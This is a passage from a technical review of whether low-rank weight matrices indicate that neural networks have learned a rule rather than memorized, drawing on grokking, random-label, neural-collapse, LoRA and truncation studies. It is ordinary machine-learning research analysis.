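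The query matrix has rank 4 in every run because of the architecture. Only the query from the equals sign affects the answer, and that token is the same in every input. Each of the four attention heads therefore needs only one query vector, so training produces one direction per head whatever the network learns.

Alignment between layers doesn't separate these transformers either, although it did separate Yunis and colleagues' image classifiers. Mehendale and Chopra compared the main directions that attention writes to with the main directions that the MLP block reads from. On their scale, where 1 means the directions coincide, the average was 0.92 for the networks that grokked and 0.95 for the memorizing run with the same weight decay. Their measure compares whole subspaces, whereas Yunis and colleagues matched individual singular vectors, so the two results don't directly contradict each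 other.

### MLPs trained on shuffled sums

Mehendale and Chopra also trained five MLPs on addition modulo 97 with shuffled answers. In these networks, the effective rank of the first layer fell from 115.0 to 113.7, or 1.1 percent. In the 15 MLPs with the correct answers, it fell from 116.1 to 104.0, or 10.5 percent. The final ranks of the two groups were well separated, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 2.1, respectively.

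The same comparison at step 15,000 would have shown no sign of a rule. The MLPs trained on correct answers had already generalized by then, but their effective rank of 115.6 was still slightly higher than the value from which the random-label networks' effective rank began to fall.

The random-label MLPs also failed to store all their answers. They reached 90 percent training accuracy around step 7,300 but ended at 84 percent. The late fall in rank in the other group came from the way AdamW handles very small gradients. A network that still gets 16 percent of its training sums wrong probably has larger gradients and may never reach that stage. The gap in rank could therefore come from how well each group fitted its data rather than from the difference between a rule and a lookup table.

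Different weight decays can also reverse which networks lose more rank. MLPs that learned the correct sums with a weight decay of 0.1 lost 0.5 percent of their effective rank, less than MLPs trained on random labels lost with a weight decay of 0.01.

### A score based on Fourier waves

For modular addition, a measure built on Fourier waves might separate the two kinds of network better than effective rank does. Mehendale and Chopra's periodicity score, the Fourier inverse participation ratio, is such a measure, which they took from Doshi and colleagues. For one neuron it is

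$$\sum_{f=0}^{p-1}\hat w(f)^4, \qquad \text{with}\quad \sum_{f=0}^{p-1}\hat w(f)^2=1,$$

where ŵ(f) is the strength of frequency f in the neuron's input weights and p is the modulus. The score for a layer is the average over its neurons. It is 1 divided by the participation ratio, with the strengths of the waves in place of the singular values. A pure cosine wave splits its power equally between f and p − f, which gives 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

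According to Mehendale and Chopra, Doshi and colleagues use the score to tell generalizing neurons from memorizing ones and find that it rises during grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether this rise could predict grokking. They used an initial stretch of training as a baseline and triggered an alarm when the score exceeded its baseline mean by three standard deviations.

With a baseline of 5,000 steps, the alarm went off before grokking began in all 15 MLPs and all 14 transformers that grokked. It also went off in all five random-label MLPs and all seven transformers that never grokked. In the MLPs trained on correct labels, it nearly always went off as soon as the baseline ended, whether the baseline lasted 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 steps. A slow upward drift is enough to produce that pattern.

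These false alarms rule out a rise in the score as a sign that a network is about to generalize. The score's final level could still be a sign that a network has generalized, because any clear increase, however small, triggers the alarm. The MLPs that grokked ended at 0.457, close to the maximum for pure waves.

The same kind of alarm failed when Mehendale and Chopra applied it to singular values. They measured how strongly the singular values of the matrix that feeds the transformer's MLP block concentrate in a few directions. The alarm went off in all seven runs that never grokked when the baseline was 2,500 or 5,000 steps, and in three of them when it was 10,000. They tried 63 combinations of measure, baseline and threshold on the MLPs, and only one, which used the size of the gradient, detected grokking early in every run without a false alarm. They treat that result as exploratory because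 they tried so many combinations.

### Comparing ranks without a common threshold

No single cut-off for effective rank separates networks that generalize from networks that memorize across the two architectures. The memorizing transformer with a weight decay of 1.0 ended with an effective rank of at most about 65 in the matrix that feeds its MLP block, while the MLPs that had learned to add ended at 104 in their first layer. Both matrices have 128 singular directions. Any cut-off high enough to classify the MLPs as low-rank would also classify the memorizing transformer as low-rank.

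Within one architecture, a cut-off can work for a particular matrix at a particular step. At the end of training, a limit of 40 directions on the 99 percent count for the input of the MLP block would separate all seven memorizing transformers from the typical grokked one. The same limit for the embedding table would misclassify three of the seven. The limit would also be less reliable at step 12,500, when the transformers that had passed their onset averaged 32 directions with a standard deviation of 13.

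To interpret the rank of an unfamiliar network, a researcher would therefore need to train a second network on shuffled labels, with the same architecture, optimizer, weight decay and number of steps. After checking that the second network fits those labels, the researcher can compare the rank of the same matrix in both. A clearly lower rank in the original network is evidence that it hasn't simply stored its answers, but similar ranks aren't evidence that it has, since the MLPs at step 15,000 had learned the rule and still had the rank of memorizing networks. The comparison also covers only the lookup solutions that this training method tends to find, and other methods can produce memorizing networks of very low rank.

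## Memorizing networks that are low-rank

Lookup solutions don't need high rank. The two-layer construction by Zhang and colleagues fits any labels on n examples of d numbers each with 2n + d weights, and its first layer has rank 1. The memorizing transformers and MLPs of the previous section kept more directions than networks that had learned a rule, but this shows only which lookup solutions their training found.

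### A lookup table behind a rank-one layer

Every neuron in the construction multiplies the input x by the same vector q. The neurons differ only in their thresholds t_j and output weights w_j:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\max(q^{\top}x-t_j,\;0).$$

The first-layer matrix consists of n copies of the row q. It has a single nonzero singular value, so its exact rank, effective rank and stable rank are all 1. The thresholds are bias terms, which rank measurements usually leave out. Adding them to the matrix as an extra column would raise its rank to 2.

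To store a set of answers, we choose q so that each example gets its own number z = q^⊤x, and sort the examples by that number. We then place one threshold just below each example's number, so that t₁ < z₁ < t₂ < z₂ and so on. The first example activates only the first neuron, the second activates the first two, and each later example activates one more. We can therefore set the first output weight to give the first answer, the second to correct the output for the second example, and so on through the list.

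Suppose three examples have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 0, 1 and 0. The output weights must satisfy

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0\\1.5&0.5&0\\2.5&1.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\\w_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row gives w₁ = 0. The second becomes 0.5w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 2. The third becomes 3 + 0.5w₃ = 0, so w₃ = −6. Choosing three other labels would change only these output weights. The outputs between and beyond the stored examples have no particular meaning. For example, an input that lands at 2.5 gets the output 2, and one that lands at 4 gets −4.

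The features of this network have full exact rank, because each example activates a neuron that no earlier example did. But for thousands of evenly spaced examples with thresholds halfway between them, their effective rank is only about 3, regardless of how many answers the network stores. All the activations grow together as z increases, so one direction accounts for about three quarters of the sum of the singular values. The differences between neighbouring examples are in the many weak directions.

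### Storing sums modulo 113

The same construction can store a table for modular addition. It assigns each pair (a, b) a different number, 113a + b, ranging from 0 to 12,768. For one-hot inputs, the first half of the vector q holds the possible values of a, each multiplied by 113, and the second half holds the possible values of b. With one neuron per training pair, a network of about 3,800 neurons reproduces the training answers, and it would do the same for shuffled answers. A learned embedding table could also have rank 1 if it placed the numbers 0 to 112 in order along a line.

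The rank of the output layer depends on what the network has to produce. With a single output, such as a yes-or-no answer, the output layer has one row, so every weight matrix in the network has rank 1. With 113 outputs and a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, the output layer must have rank 113 if every answer occurs in the training set. The network then stores most of its information in a wide matrix of high rank.

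That matrix can also have rank 1 if the right answer only has to score highest. Let the hidden layer produce the stored answer as a single number y, and give each possible answer c the score

$$c\,y-\tfrac12c^2 .$$

The second term is a bias. If y is 17, the score is 144.5 for the answer 17, 144 for both 16 and 18, and lower for answers further away. The weights from neuron j to the 113 scores are w_j times the numbers 0 to 112, so the output matrix has rank 1.

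| Network | Rank of the layer that reads the numbers | Rank of the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, one output | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup table, 113 scores, right answer highest | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup table, 113 scores, exact targets of 1 and 0 | 1 | 113 |
| Fourier rule in a transformer, five frequencies | 10 | 10 |

The lookup tables in the first two rows always have lower rank than the rule, even when the rule uses four frequencies and needs a rank of about 8. This is possible because rank limits the number of directions, not the number of adjustable weights. Recording 3,800 answers takes about 26,000 bits, and a rank-1 output layer still has a separate weight w_j for each of its 3,800 neurons, which is more than enough capacity to store them.

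Training is unlikely to arrive at this solution. Two different one-hot pairs are at least 1.4 apart, but projecting all 12,769 pairs onto one line squeezes them together. In the layout above, if q has length 1, neighbouring pairs are only about 0.00003 apart, even when q's entries are centred on zero to widen the gaps. The network needs very large weights to switch between unrelated answers over that distance, and weight decay penalizes large weights. A network whose first layer uses many directions can keep the pairs further apart and store the same answers with smaller weights. This helps explain why the memorizing networks that researchers have trained on modular addition look nothing like the construction.

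Weight decay doesn't generally prevent memorization, though. Zhang and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels and weight decay. Inception and an MLP with three hidden layers reached 100 percent training accuracy, and an MLP with one hidden layer reached 99.21 percent. Only AlexNet, an older convolutional network, failed to converge. The construction shows that low-rank lookup solutions exist, but we need evidence from trained networks to show that training can produce them.

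### Neural collapse with random labels

Image classifiers often end up with low-rank features in their last hidden layer, whether or not their labels make sense. In neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho first described, continued training after the network has fitted its data draws the features of all training examples in a class towards a single point. With K classes, this leaves K points. Subtracting their average from each point gives K vectors of equal length, with the largest possible equal angles between them. Each pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1), and together the vectors span K − 1 dimensions.

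For ten equally large classes, the centred features therefore have nine equal singular values, so their effective rank and stable rank are both 9, however wide the layer is. Without centring, the average usually adds a tenth direction, because ReLU features cannot be negative and so don't average to zero.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, tested whether neural collapse depends on the images. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained four-layer MLPs and ResNet-18 models of different widths. Wider networks fitted more of the random labels, and their features generally collapsed more completely. Sufficiently wide networks fitted all the labels. These networks could only memorize the labels, yet their last-layer features approached the same simple arrangement as those of a network trained on true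 labels.

Their theory explains why the labels don't matter. Like Garrod and colleagues' model, it treats each training example's last-layer features as free parameters, so it applies equally to true and shuffled labels. With cross-entropy and weight decay, and more features than classes, every global minimum is a collapsed solution and there are no other local minima. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) points out that such a model has "no hope of generalizing to a test set", because it defines features only for training examples.

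Even with true labels, collapse was a poor guide to test accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with three optimizers. The features collapsed with all three, but test accuracy differed notably.

This counterexample applies to features measured on the training set. Huh and colleagues' intuition that memorizing networks have higher rank is about features on test data, and the collapse of training features doesn't determine where unseen images fall in feature space.

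Memorizing some wrong labels among many correct ones can make the collapse less complete. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) found that the features of a class spread out more when the network had to memorize noisy examples. They explain this with a model in which the network cannot give every example an arbitrary representation. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their narrower, lower-capacity networks also collapsed less.

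Many small singular values can raise the effective rank enough to hide a collapse. Suppose nine singular values equal 1 and another 500 equal 0.01. The stable rank is 9.05, but the effective rank is over 70, because the 500 small values make up more than a third of the sum of all the singular values. Two networks with almost the same degree of collapse can therefore have very different effective ranks.

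*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports that the entropy of last-layer features also fell in MLPs that did not go on to grok, and concludes that low entropy is not, in general, sufficient for generalization. This entropy is closely related to effective rank, so the result is direct evidence against treating a fall in feature rank as a sign that a network has learned a rule.

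### Where a memorizing classifier keeps its high rank

Collapse in the last layer is compatible with the high-rank middle layers that Yunis and colleagues found under random labels. The network still has to bring together images that share only an arbitrary label, and it may need most of its layers to do so.

Effective depth is one way to measure where in a network the classes become separable. *Neural Collapse* (2022) defines it as the first layer where the error of a simple classifier falls below a chosen limit. The classifier averages the features of each class at that layer and assigns every example to the nearest average. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trained convolutional networks and MLPs on CIFAR-10 and simpler image datasets, and found that effective depth tends to increase with the share of corrupted labels.

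Harder tasks with ordinary labels have a similar effect. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and Stengel, 2023) found some collapse in most hidden layers, generally more in deeper ones. Networks needed only their early layers to learn simple datasets but used all their layers for difficult ones. Randomly labeled data is an extreme case of a difficult dataset, so we expect its classes to come together in later layers.

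The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Yunis and colleagues measured the rank of weights in networks trained without weight decay, while Zhu and colleagues used weight decay and measured the last layer. Neither study followed both the middle layers' weights and the last layer's features in the same random-label network. The last hidden layer of a classifier with few classes is a poor place to use rank to detect memorization, because training favours low rank there whether or not the network memorizes.

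### Rank-one updates that memorize text

Language models can memorize large amounts of text through changes of very low rank. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to train an existing model further. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W+\frac{s}{r}\,BA .$$

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and s is a fixed scale. Training adjusts only A and B, which together form the adapter, so the change to W has rank at most r.

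*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much such adapters can store by training them on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and no sequence helps to predict another. If the trained model needs fewer than 704 bits to encode a sequence, it must have stored the difference.

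Rank-1 adapters on all the linear layers of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98 percent of the information in 800 sequences. With 3,200 sequences, the share dropped to 54 percent, but the total rose to about 1.2 million bits, or 2.2 bits per trainable weight. That total is more than 45 times the bits needed to write down the training answers for addition modulo 113. The amount stored was still growing after 16,000 steps, and longer training raised it to 2.5 bits per trainable weight.

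The adapters had learned no rule that helped with other sequences. In long runs on a much smaller model, with 2.2 million weights, Tan and colleagues found that the adapted models saved less than 0.25 bits on each of 1,024 unseen random sequences. In that model, rank-1 adapters stored 2.4 bits per trainable weight, rank-16 adapters stored 3.4, and ordinary training of all the weights stored 3.95.

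Rank did affect the total. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that an adapter's capacity is finite and grows with its rank, although lower ranks could store more per trainable weight. Tan and colleagues found the opposite for random tokens, so storage per weight may depend on the kind of data or how long the adapters train.

Comparing adapters by rank alone can be misleading. With nearly the same number of trainable weights, rank-5 adapters on the small model's MLP layers stored 51 percent more bits per weight than rank-8 adapters on its attention layers. The gap was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where a rank-1 MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per weight and a rank-3 attention adapter stored only 0.53. Qwen's attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, so better settings might narrow the gap.

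Adapters with the same rank and the same test accuracy can also differ in how much they memorize. Tan and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters to read an entry from a personnel record, and mixed in secret codes that the model could only know by storing them. They trained one group directly on the right answers and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own answers when they are correct. Both groups answered all the ordinary held-out questions correctly. The directly trained group stored 92 percent of the information in the two-digit codes, while the GRPO group stored none, because it rarely produced the right code and so was rarely rewarded for it.

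Only the change to the weights has low rank in these experiments. The original matrices generally have many more directions, so the rank of W′ would not look unusual. The results are therefore evidence against treating a low-rank change since the start of training as a sign that the network has learned a rule. The experimenters also imposed the limit on rank. Gradient descent can find a lookup solution when restricted to a rank-1 change, but this doesn't show that it would still find a rank-1 solution without that restriction.

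### Networks that lose the ability to generalize

Large singular values can also appear while a network is getting worse. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained an MLP on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for ten million steps without weight decay. The network grokked, and its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps, then fell to about 50 percent while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this late phase anti-grokking. The modular-addition runs by Mehendale and Chopra and by Truong ended after at most 200,000 steps, too soon to show a decline on this timescale.

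A second paper, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), found the same phase in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, whose test accuracy fell from 100 to 60 percent. The paper describes both networks as falling back to chance, but guessing would give 10 percent for digits and under 1 percent for modular addition, so the networks had lost much but not all of their ability to generalize.

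Prakash and Martin detect the phase by shuffling all the entries of a weight matrix. Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the entries are arranged, so the singular values should stay within the range known for random matrices. They call a value far above that range a correlation trap. The MNIST network's first layer had no traps before or during grokking and an average of 7.5 at the end. In the transformer, the average rose from 0 to 4.9 traps per matrix.

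A single extreme weight can cause a trap, because shuffling moves the weight without shrinking it. In the MNIST network's first layer, one weight had reached about −14.8. The strongest input direction had also changed from a smooth ring into a shape like the digit 8. Prakash and Martin take this change as a sign that the layer was storing particular training examples.

Neither paper reports effective rank or stable rank, but the size of that weight allows a rough estimate of its effect on both. With the starting weights described in the paper, this 200 by 784 matrix has a largest singular value of about 7 and a stable rank of about 88. Changing only one weight, to −14.8, would raise the largest singular value to about 16 and lower the stable rank to about 18. The effective rank would barely change, staying above 190 out of 200. The drop in stable rank would therefore look like strong compression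 just as the network was losing its ability to generalize. The rest of the real matrix changed too, so the final values of these measures could be quite different.

The transformer's embedding table is harder to interpret. At its best, three frequencies held 89 percent of the table's power, but by the end they held only 12 percent. The table may have spread over many more directions, but the drop could also come from a single very large entry, which has equal power at every frequency and adds only one direction. Prakash and Martin also mention rank collapse in some layers, based on an excess of singular values near zero in the shuffled matrices. Neither observation shows whether the table's effective rank rose or fell.

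Their other measure is the exponent α of a power law fitted to the largest squared singular values. A lower α means that a few values are much larger than the rest. From peak accuracy to the end of training, the average α fell from 2.9 to 1.1 in the MNIST network but rose from 2.0 to 3.9 in the transformer, so the loss of generalization had no consistent effect on how concentrated the singular values appeared by this measure. The researchers warn, however, that traps can make the fit unreliable.

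Traps also occurred in a network that still generalized well. With a weight decay of 0.01, the MNIST network ended with two traps in its first layer and one in its second, but its test accuracy dropped only slightly from its peak. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) found more traps and a larger drop in accuracy without weight decay than with it. The number of traps may therefore be a better indicator of damage to generalization than their presence alone.

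## How many singular directions a trained network uses

Singular values describe a matrix, but they don't show how much the network depends on each direction. A weak direction matters if later layers amplify it, and a strong one doesn't if they ignore it. Truncation tests this. The experimenter deletes the weakest directions of a trained matrix, leaves the other weights alone and runs the network again. With k directions left, the matrix is

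$$W_{[k]}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

No rank-k matrix is closer to a weight matrix W in Frobenius norm than the one made by keeping only W's k largest singular values and their directions. If the network works as well with the top ten directions as with 128, it needs at most ten. It might need fewer, because a smaller set of different directions could also work.

### Counting by accuracy and by outputs

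Mehendale and Chopra count directions in two ways. The accuracy count is the smallest k at which the truncated network keeps 99 percent of its test accuracy. The output count is the smallest k for which

$$\|f_{[k]}-f\|_F\le 0.1\,\|f\|_F ,$$

where f lists the network's outputs for all test inputs and f_[k] lists them after truncation. For networks trained with cross-entropy, they first subtract each input's average score, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

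Accuracy depends only on which score is highest, so the accuracy count also depends on the margin. Suppose a layer has two directions whose effects on the scores of two possible answers add together, and the first answer is correct.

| | Strong direction | Weak direction | Both together | Change if the weak one is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.2 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 26 percent |
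| Later | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.2 and −0.1 | 1.1 and 0.2 | 20 percent |

Early in training, deleting the weak direction makes the network answer incorrectly, so the accuracy count is 2. Later the network answers correctly without it, and the accuracy count falls to 1. The weak direction still contributes exactly as much as before, and the output count is 2 both times. The accuracy count depends on the margin relative to the effect of the deleted direction. Doubling every score would change neither count.

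### Transformers that grok end with about ten directions per matrix

In the transformers that add modulo 97, both counts are low. The accuracy count averages 7.7 for the embedding table, 8.7 for the output of the MLP block, 8.8 for the output layer and 13.0 for the input to the MLP block. The output counts for the same matrices are between 8 and 13, so large margins don't explain the low accuracy counts. Three of the four accuracy counts are close to 8.4, the number of directions that the transformers' frequencies require.

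These networks used many more directions before they generalized. Mehendale and Chopra found that 3,000 steps before the grokking onset, when test accuracy averaged 16 percent, the output counts were between 27 and 53, depending on the matrix. At the onset, they were between 11 and 17.

The output count also fell earlier than the effective rank. For the matrix that feeds the MLP block, the output count had completed half of its fall 862 steps before the onset, whereas the effective rank fell most steeply 905 steps after it. The outputs seem to stop depending on many directions before the singular values of those directions shrink. Weight decay may explain the delay. It shrinks the weights by 0.1 percent per step, so it would reduce an unused direction to 17 percent of its size over the 1,767 steps between these two points.

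The network's accuracy depends on which directions are kept. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by projecting each matrix onto random subspaces with as many dimensions as its accuracy count. Test accuracy fell to 12.5 percent for the MLP block's input matrix, 8.0 percent for its output matrix, 6.0 percent for the output layer and 1.3 percent for the embedding table. When they kept the strongest directions instead, test accuracy stayed above 99 percent in every case.

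The seven transformers that memorized without grokking have higher output counts than the grokked networks in all four matrices. The table gives their counts at the end of training and those of the grokked networks 3,000 steps after the onset.

| Matrix | Largest possible | Grokked | Memorizing, weight decay 1.0 | Memorizing, weight decay 0.1 or 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 97 | 8.6 | 23 | 29–38 |
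| Input to the MLP block | 128 | 13.8 | 26 | 30–37 |
| Output of the MLP block | 128 | 9.0 | 49 | 48–69 |
| Output layer | 98 | 8.9 | 55 | 53–83 |

We can compare these counts with the number of directions that carry 99 percent of the sum of the squared singular values. This singular-value count allows a 10 percent error in the weights, while the output count allows the same percentage error in the outputs. For the embedding table, the singular-value count hardly separated grokked networks from memorizing ones. The output count separates them clearly, because a grokked network's outputs don't depend on the table's directions with small singular values.

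For the input to the MLP block, the gap shrinks instead. The memorizing run with a weight decay of 1.0 needs 68 directions to reproduce its weights but only 26 to reproduce its outputs. However, these outputs are for test pairs, which a memorizing network mostly gets wrong. It might need more directions to reproduce the answers it has stored.

In these transformers, the output count is therefore stronger evidence than the spectrum. Computing it requires inputs but no labels, so researchers could also use it on a network whose rule they don't know.

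### MLPs that seem to compress but don't

In the MLPs trained with mean squared error, the two counts disagree. Mehendale and Chopra give these averages for the first layer, which has 128 directions:

| Step | Effective rank | Accuracy count | Output count | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 115.8 | 119.3 | 122.4 | 0.025 |
| 20,000 | 114.4 | 64.9 | 122.3 | 0.470 |
| 100,000 | 104.0 | 89.1 | 127.3 | 0.611 |

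The accuracy count was still about 110 at step 12,500, around the onset of generalization, and fell about 40 percent to 65 by step 20,000. The output count hardly changed, so the drop comes from the growing margin rather than from a more compressed solution. The output count can't be used here to tell whether a network has learned a rule either, since it was 116 for untrained networks and 123 for networks trained on random labels, measured on their training inputs.

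The loss explains the high output count, since leaving out even one frequency changes the outputs by more than the permitted 10 percent. Even with a limit of 50 percent, a network that matches its targets could drop only 12 of its 48 frequencies.

After step 20,000, effective rank falls while both counts rise. The strongest 65 directions grow by half, and the other 63 stay nearly the same size. This lowers the effective rank, but it also makes the weak directions matter more, because each neuron squares its input. If h_s is the part of the input that comes from the strong directions and h_w the part from the weak ones, deleting the weak directions removes

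$$(h_s+h_w)^2-h_s^2 = 2h_sh_w+h_w^2 .$$

The first term grows with the strong directions even if the weak ones don't change. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, its median effect on the outputs rose from 0.61 to 1.15, while the margin rose only from 0.47 to 0.61. An MLP cut down to its strongest 65 directions scored 99 percent at step 20,000 but 58 percent at the end. So a fall in effective rank can make a network harder to compress.

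Noise in the weak directions also lowers accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra added noise to the neurons' inputs in the fully trained MLPs, at 30 percent of the inputs' size. Accuracy fell to 92 percent when they confined the noise to the directions included in the accuracy count, and to 71 percent when they confined it to the weak directions left out of the count.

MLPs trained with cross-entropy come to use fewer singular directions, but only long after they generalize. Their outputs depended on about 120 directions around the onset of generalization, and by the end of training on 70 at the higher learning rate and 81 at the lower one. The final count was close to the effective rank at the higher learning rate (71) but not at the lower one (102), so the two do not match in general.

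The accuracy count can also match a prediction by chance. For MLPs that multiply modulo 97, doubling the number of frequencies that hold 99 percent of the power gives a prediction of 90.0, and the accuracy count at the end of training is 89.8. For addition modulo 113, the same calculation gives 105.5, but the count is 85.5.

### Removing half of every matrix

Mehendale and Chopra truncate one matrix at a time. Truncating all of them at once is a harder test, because the error from one layer passes into the next. Yunis and colleagues truncated every matrix except the final layer's in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a language model. At each stage of training, they deleted either the weaker or the stronger half of each matrix's singular values, without training the network further.

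With only the stronger half of their singular directions, all four models stayed close to their full performance, according to plots of the training and validation loss. Small errors in many layers evidently don't have to add up to a failure. But keeping half of the directions is a mild test of low rank, because even in a large square random matrix, the stronger half accounts for 89 percent of the sum of the squared singular values. None of the four models was a memorizing network, so the result doesn't show whether a lookup solution would also keep its performance.

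### Xu's case for full-rank solutions

Xu (2025) concludes in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* that the weight matrices of grokked transformers are effectively full-rank. (The paper is dated February 2025 but cites work from February 2026, so it is probably a year newer.) Xu trained each transformer simultaneously on addition, multiplication and x² + y², all modulo 97, with every layer except the last shared between tasks. Xu used three model sizes and five levels of weight decay, and all 15 combinations grokked.

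Xu then truncated all attention and MLP matrices to rank 64 at once, keeping the embedding table and output layers intact. The table shows average accuracy on the three tasks. Before truncation, every network scored about 98 percent or more.

| Weight decay | 2 layers, width 128 | 4 layers, width 128 | 4 layers, width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67 percent | 87 percent | 74 percent |
| 0.3 | 22 percent | 38 percent | 70 percent |
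| 1.0 | 3.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 8.2 percent |

Reaching 90 percent of the sum of the squared singular values required, on average, 50 to 52 percent of a matrix's directions in the two narrower models and 44 to 50 percent in the widest. Reaching 99 percent required 77 to 80 percent. Xu infers that the networks spread what they have learned over all the directions of every matrix, and that stronger weight decay makes them rely more on directions with small singular values. If so, low rank would be a poor sign that a network has learned a rule, even in transformers.

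### The starting weights in Xu's test

Xu truncated the change in the weights since initialization and then added the starting weights back, rather than truncating the trained matrices themselves. The starting weights may explain the results better than the learned solution does. This is an inference from the paper's training settings, not one of Xu's findings.

The optimizer's weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.001λ at each step, where λ is the weight decay setting. With λ = 1.0, the two-layer model grokked after about 25,000 steps and the widest model after 6,400. By then, less than 0.2 percent of the starting weights remained in either model. With λ = 0.1, the two-layer model took about 157,000 steps, and less than a millionth of its starting weights remained. The change in the weights over training therefore includes almost all of the random starting matrix, with its sign reversed.

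The singular values of the change also look largely random. In a large square random matrix, the top 51 percent of directions account for 90 percent of the sum of the squared singular values, and the top 77 percent account for 99 percent. These shares are close to Xu's figures. Xu's averages probably include MLP matrices that are twice as long as they are wide. With four square matrices and two of these per layer, the averages for pure noise would be 56 and 82 percent. The observed shares are a little lower, as we would expect if training had added a few strong directions to the noise.

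Truncation then fails because the truncated change cancels only part of the starting matrix, and the rest stays in the network as noise. Suppose that the trained matrix has rank 10 and 128 rows and columns. Keeping 64 directions of the change leaves about a third of the starting matrix's norm, and reducing that to a tenth takes about 99 directions. Xu reports that accuracy began to recover at ranks of 80 to 100.

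The same noise could explain the effect of weight decay. Stronger decay usually leaves smaller trained weights, so the same amount of leftover noise does more harm. With weak decay, the widest model kept 74 percent accuracy with a quarter of its singular directions, so its solution probably doesn't need them all.

Xu contrasts the failed truncations with a method that succeeds. Most of the change during training lies along a few directions in the space of all weights, and five of them restored 93 to 99 percent accuracy. But each direction has a value for every weight in the network, so a single direction can cancel the starting values in every matrix. The method's success is therefore weak evidence about the rank of any one matrix.

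The companion paper doesn't provide independent support. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, also truncates the change since initialization, and finds accuracy at chance with rank 64 and above 99 percent with all 128 directions. The paper also reports that scaling the change up or down by 5 percent destroys accuracy. With a scaling factor c, the resulting weights are

$$W_{\text{init}}+c\,(W_{\text{final}}-W_{\text{init}})=c\,W_{\text{final}}+(1-c)\,W_{\text{init}} .$$

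The test therefore also mixes in 5 percent of the random starting weights. The harm from this depends on how small the trained weights have become.

Xu found that one singular direction became dominant in the trained query matrices around the time of grokking. This doesn't fit the view that the weights are full-rank, but attention over only two input tokens may need few directions regardless of what the network learns.

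The three tasks could still require more directions than addition alone. If each task used as many frequencies as Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, with no overlap between tasks, a shared matrix would need about 25 directions. This rough estimate is well below 64, but truncating every matrix at once could raise the number needed.

Rerunning the test on the trained matrices themselves would settle whether the claim holds. If Xu's networks still answered correctly with 25 or 30 directions per matrix, the starting weights would be the likely cause of the earlier failures. If accuracy still collapsed at rank 64, the claim would hold. A second check would keep the full trained weights and add only the part of the starting weights that Xu's truncation fails to cancel. If accuracy then fell as far as it did in Xu's test, that leftover noise alone could explain the result.

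## What happens when low rank is imposed or avoided

Truncating a trained network shows which directions it uses, but not whether losing the other directions helped it find the rule. To test that, researchers have to change the rank during training and see whether the network generalizes sooner, later or not at all. Any method of changing the rank also changes something else about training, so what the result shows about rank depends on the choice of control.

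### Why a rank cap needs a full-rank control

Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank of one weight matrix at a time by replacing the matrix W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. Training adjusts A and B, but the rank of their product can never exceed r.

Splitting the matrix changes training even when r is too large to limit anything. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η the learning rate. Gradient descent on W itself would change it by −ηG. Gradient descent on the two factors changes their product by

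$$\Delta(AB) = -\eta\,\big(AA^{\top}G + GB^{\top}B\big) + \eta^2\,GB^{\top}A^{\top}G .$$

The matrices AA^⊤ and B^⊤B enlarge the steps along directions in which A and B are already large. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), cited by Mehendale and Chopra, show that this can speed up the training of linear networks. Weight decay also acts differently, because applying it to A and B amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on W. The product also starts at a lower effective rank, 92.7 for the first layer of the MLP, compared with 114.6 for a single matrix with entries of the same variance.

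Factorizing a weight matrix can change training even without a rank cap, so the fair control for a cap is a network with the same factorization and an r large enough to allow full rank. Factorization without a cap made the MLPs grok about 7.5 times sooner. In transformers, factorizing the matrix that feeds the MLP block delayed the average onset of grokking from step 10,500 to step 14,100. Mehendale and Chopra suggest that weight decay explains the difference, because the nuclear-norm penalty it produces is negligible at the MLP's setting of 0.01 but strong at the transformer's setting of 1.0.

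### A delay that looks like a speed-up

The MLP results show how much the control matters. The table gives averages over three seeds for addition modulo 97.

| First layer of the MLP | Grokking onset | Effective rank at the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 12,483 | 116.2 |
| Product, full rank allowed | 1,667 | 106.3 |
| Product, rank at most 64 | 2,450 | 60.5 |
| Product, rank at most 32 | 4,133 | 31.5 |

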